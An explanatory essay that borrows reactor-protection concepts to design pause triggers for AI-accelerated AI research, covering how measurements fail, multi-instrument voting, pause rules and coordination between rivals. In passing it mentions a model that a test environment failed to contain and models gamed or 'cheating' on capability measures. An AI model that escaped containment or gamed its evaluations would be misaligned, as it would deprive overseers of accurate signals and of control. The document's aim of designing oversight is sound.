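The example assumes that the uplift grows smoothly between tests, but it can jump when staff start using a new model. The reported rise in coding speed at Anthropic, from 1.25 to 4 times normal, was a twelvefold rise in uplift, from 25% to 300%. It took seven months, whereas it would have taken 18 if uplift had doubled every five months.

Suppose the measured speed-up is 2.2, just under the trip setting, and the next model triples the uplift. The speed-up becomes 4.6. If the first measurement understated the uplift by the full factor of 1.5, the speed-up becomes 6.4, and the company has passed the safety limit without getting a signal first.

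If the trip were set low enough to cover any possible jump, development could never start. Reactor designers faced the same problem with control rods, since a rod that suddenly leaves the core can raise power faster than a trip can respond. Criterion 28 of the General Design Criteria therefore requires them to limit how much and how fast such a fault could add to the chain reaction. For AI, a rule could limit how far each model may go beyond the last one tested, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did by requiring new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute.

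AI developers have an advantage here because a new model speeds up research only once people use it for research. Evaluators can therefore test it between the end of training and its first internal use. This testing delays each model by some weeks, and the test environment has to contain the model, which OpenAI's failed to do in July.

### Several variables in place of one

No single measure of AI progress is good enough to base a pause trigger on, but a trigger could combine several, as reactor protection systems do.

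| Variable | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pace on an index of benchmarks | Allows comparison between companies | Lags behind research, and developers can tune models to it |
| Time horizon | Closer to real work | Evaluators run out of hard tasks, and cheating distorts the score |
| Speed-up that staff report | Quick and direct | Staff probably overestimate it |
| Share of research computing power that AI agents use | Auditors could check it in company records | Can rise without faster progress |

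Suppose each of the four instruments misses a dangerous speed-up one time in five, and a pause begins when two of them trip. If their errors are independent, the trigger misses a speed-up only when at least three instruments do, which happens about 3 percent of the time. If each instrument also gives a false alarm one time in five, the trigger gives one about 18 percent of the time, so this voting rule reduces misses far more than false alarms.

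The errors would not be independent. The first two rows both depend on how models behave in tests, and staff who see strong benchmark scores may report larger gains. Salem's two trip breakers seemed to provide independent protection, but both failed from the same neglect. The share of computing power is the most independent of the four measures, but it is among the data that Cunningham and colleagues could not find.

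Outside access matters for all four, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that company policies still determine it. Critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. A reactor licence makes working instruments and inspection conditions of operation, so a company could not withdraw them and keep running the reactor.

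### What a pause leaves in place

Decay heat falls steadily after a reactor trip, but a halt to AI training leaves the trained models, the data and what the researchers have learned, none of which fades quickly. If a company stops training when its models make research 3.6 times as fast, and keeps using them for research, the research still runs 3.6 times as fast.

A pause rule therefore has to say what stops. The AI Futures Project compares several forms.

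| Rule | What continues |
|---|---|
| All computing power serves outside customers | Staff keep making models cheaper to run, and companies may have produced training data in advance |
| At least 70 percent serves customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research | Capability research on the remaining 5 percent, plus whatever it gains from the safety work |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Research by people and older models |

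The third rule would lower the speed-up as well as stop it from rising. In the worked example, models nine months older would provide 3.5 times less uplift (2^(9/5)). A company at the analytical limit would drop from a speed-up of 3.6 to about 1.8, and it could do so quickly because it already has the older models. Of the three rules, this one is the most like inserting control rods. Auditors would have to look at what AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

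Restarting after a pause creates its own danger, because researchers can apply all the ideas they developed during the pause at once. The first new model may therefore be a larger jump than the margin allows. A limit on the size of each step would need to apply at restart too.

Rivals are a harder problem, because a pause by one AI company leaves others free to continue, whereas tripping one reactor does not make the plant next door more dangerous. Suppose the company in the worked example stops for good at the trip, and a rival is five months behind. Without the pause, the company would have reached the safety limit in about 8 months. The rival reaches it in about 13, so pausing alone delays reaching the limit by no more than the leader's head start, and by less if the rival steals the leader's model.

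A pause can also slow rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that restraint in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. This helps to the extent that rivals copy the leader, but it does little to slow a competitor with its own ideas and computing power.

Many of the experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that thresholds would be easy to put into practice, and several doubted that companies would halt under competitive pressure. A reactor trip avoids this problem because it is automatic, so nobody has to decide to shut down at the moment of danger. For AI, the decision would have to come earlier, in a law or agreement that triggers the same halt for all competitors.

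IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States prepare for that now by using its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Its report cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Verification would be at least as hard as choosing the trip setting, since each country would have to trust readings taken inside the other's companies.
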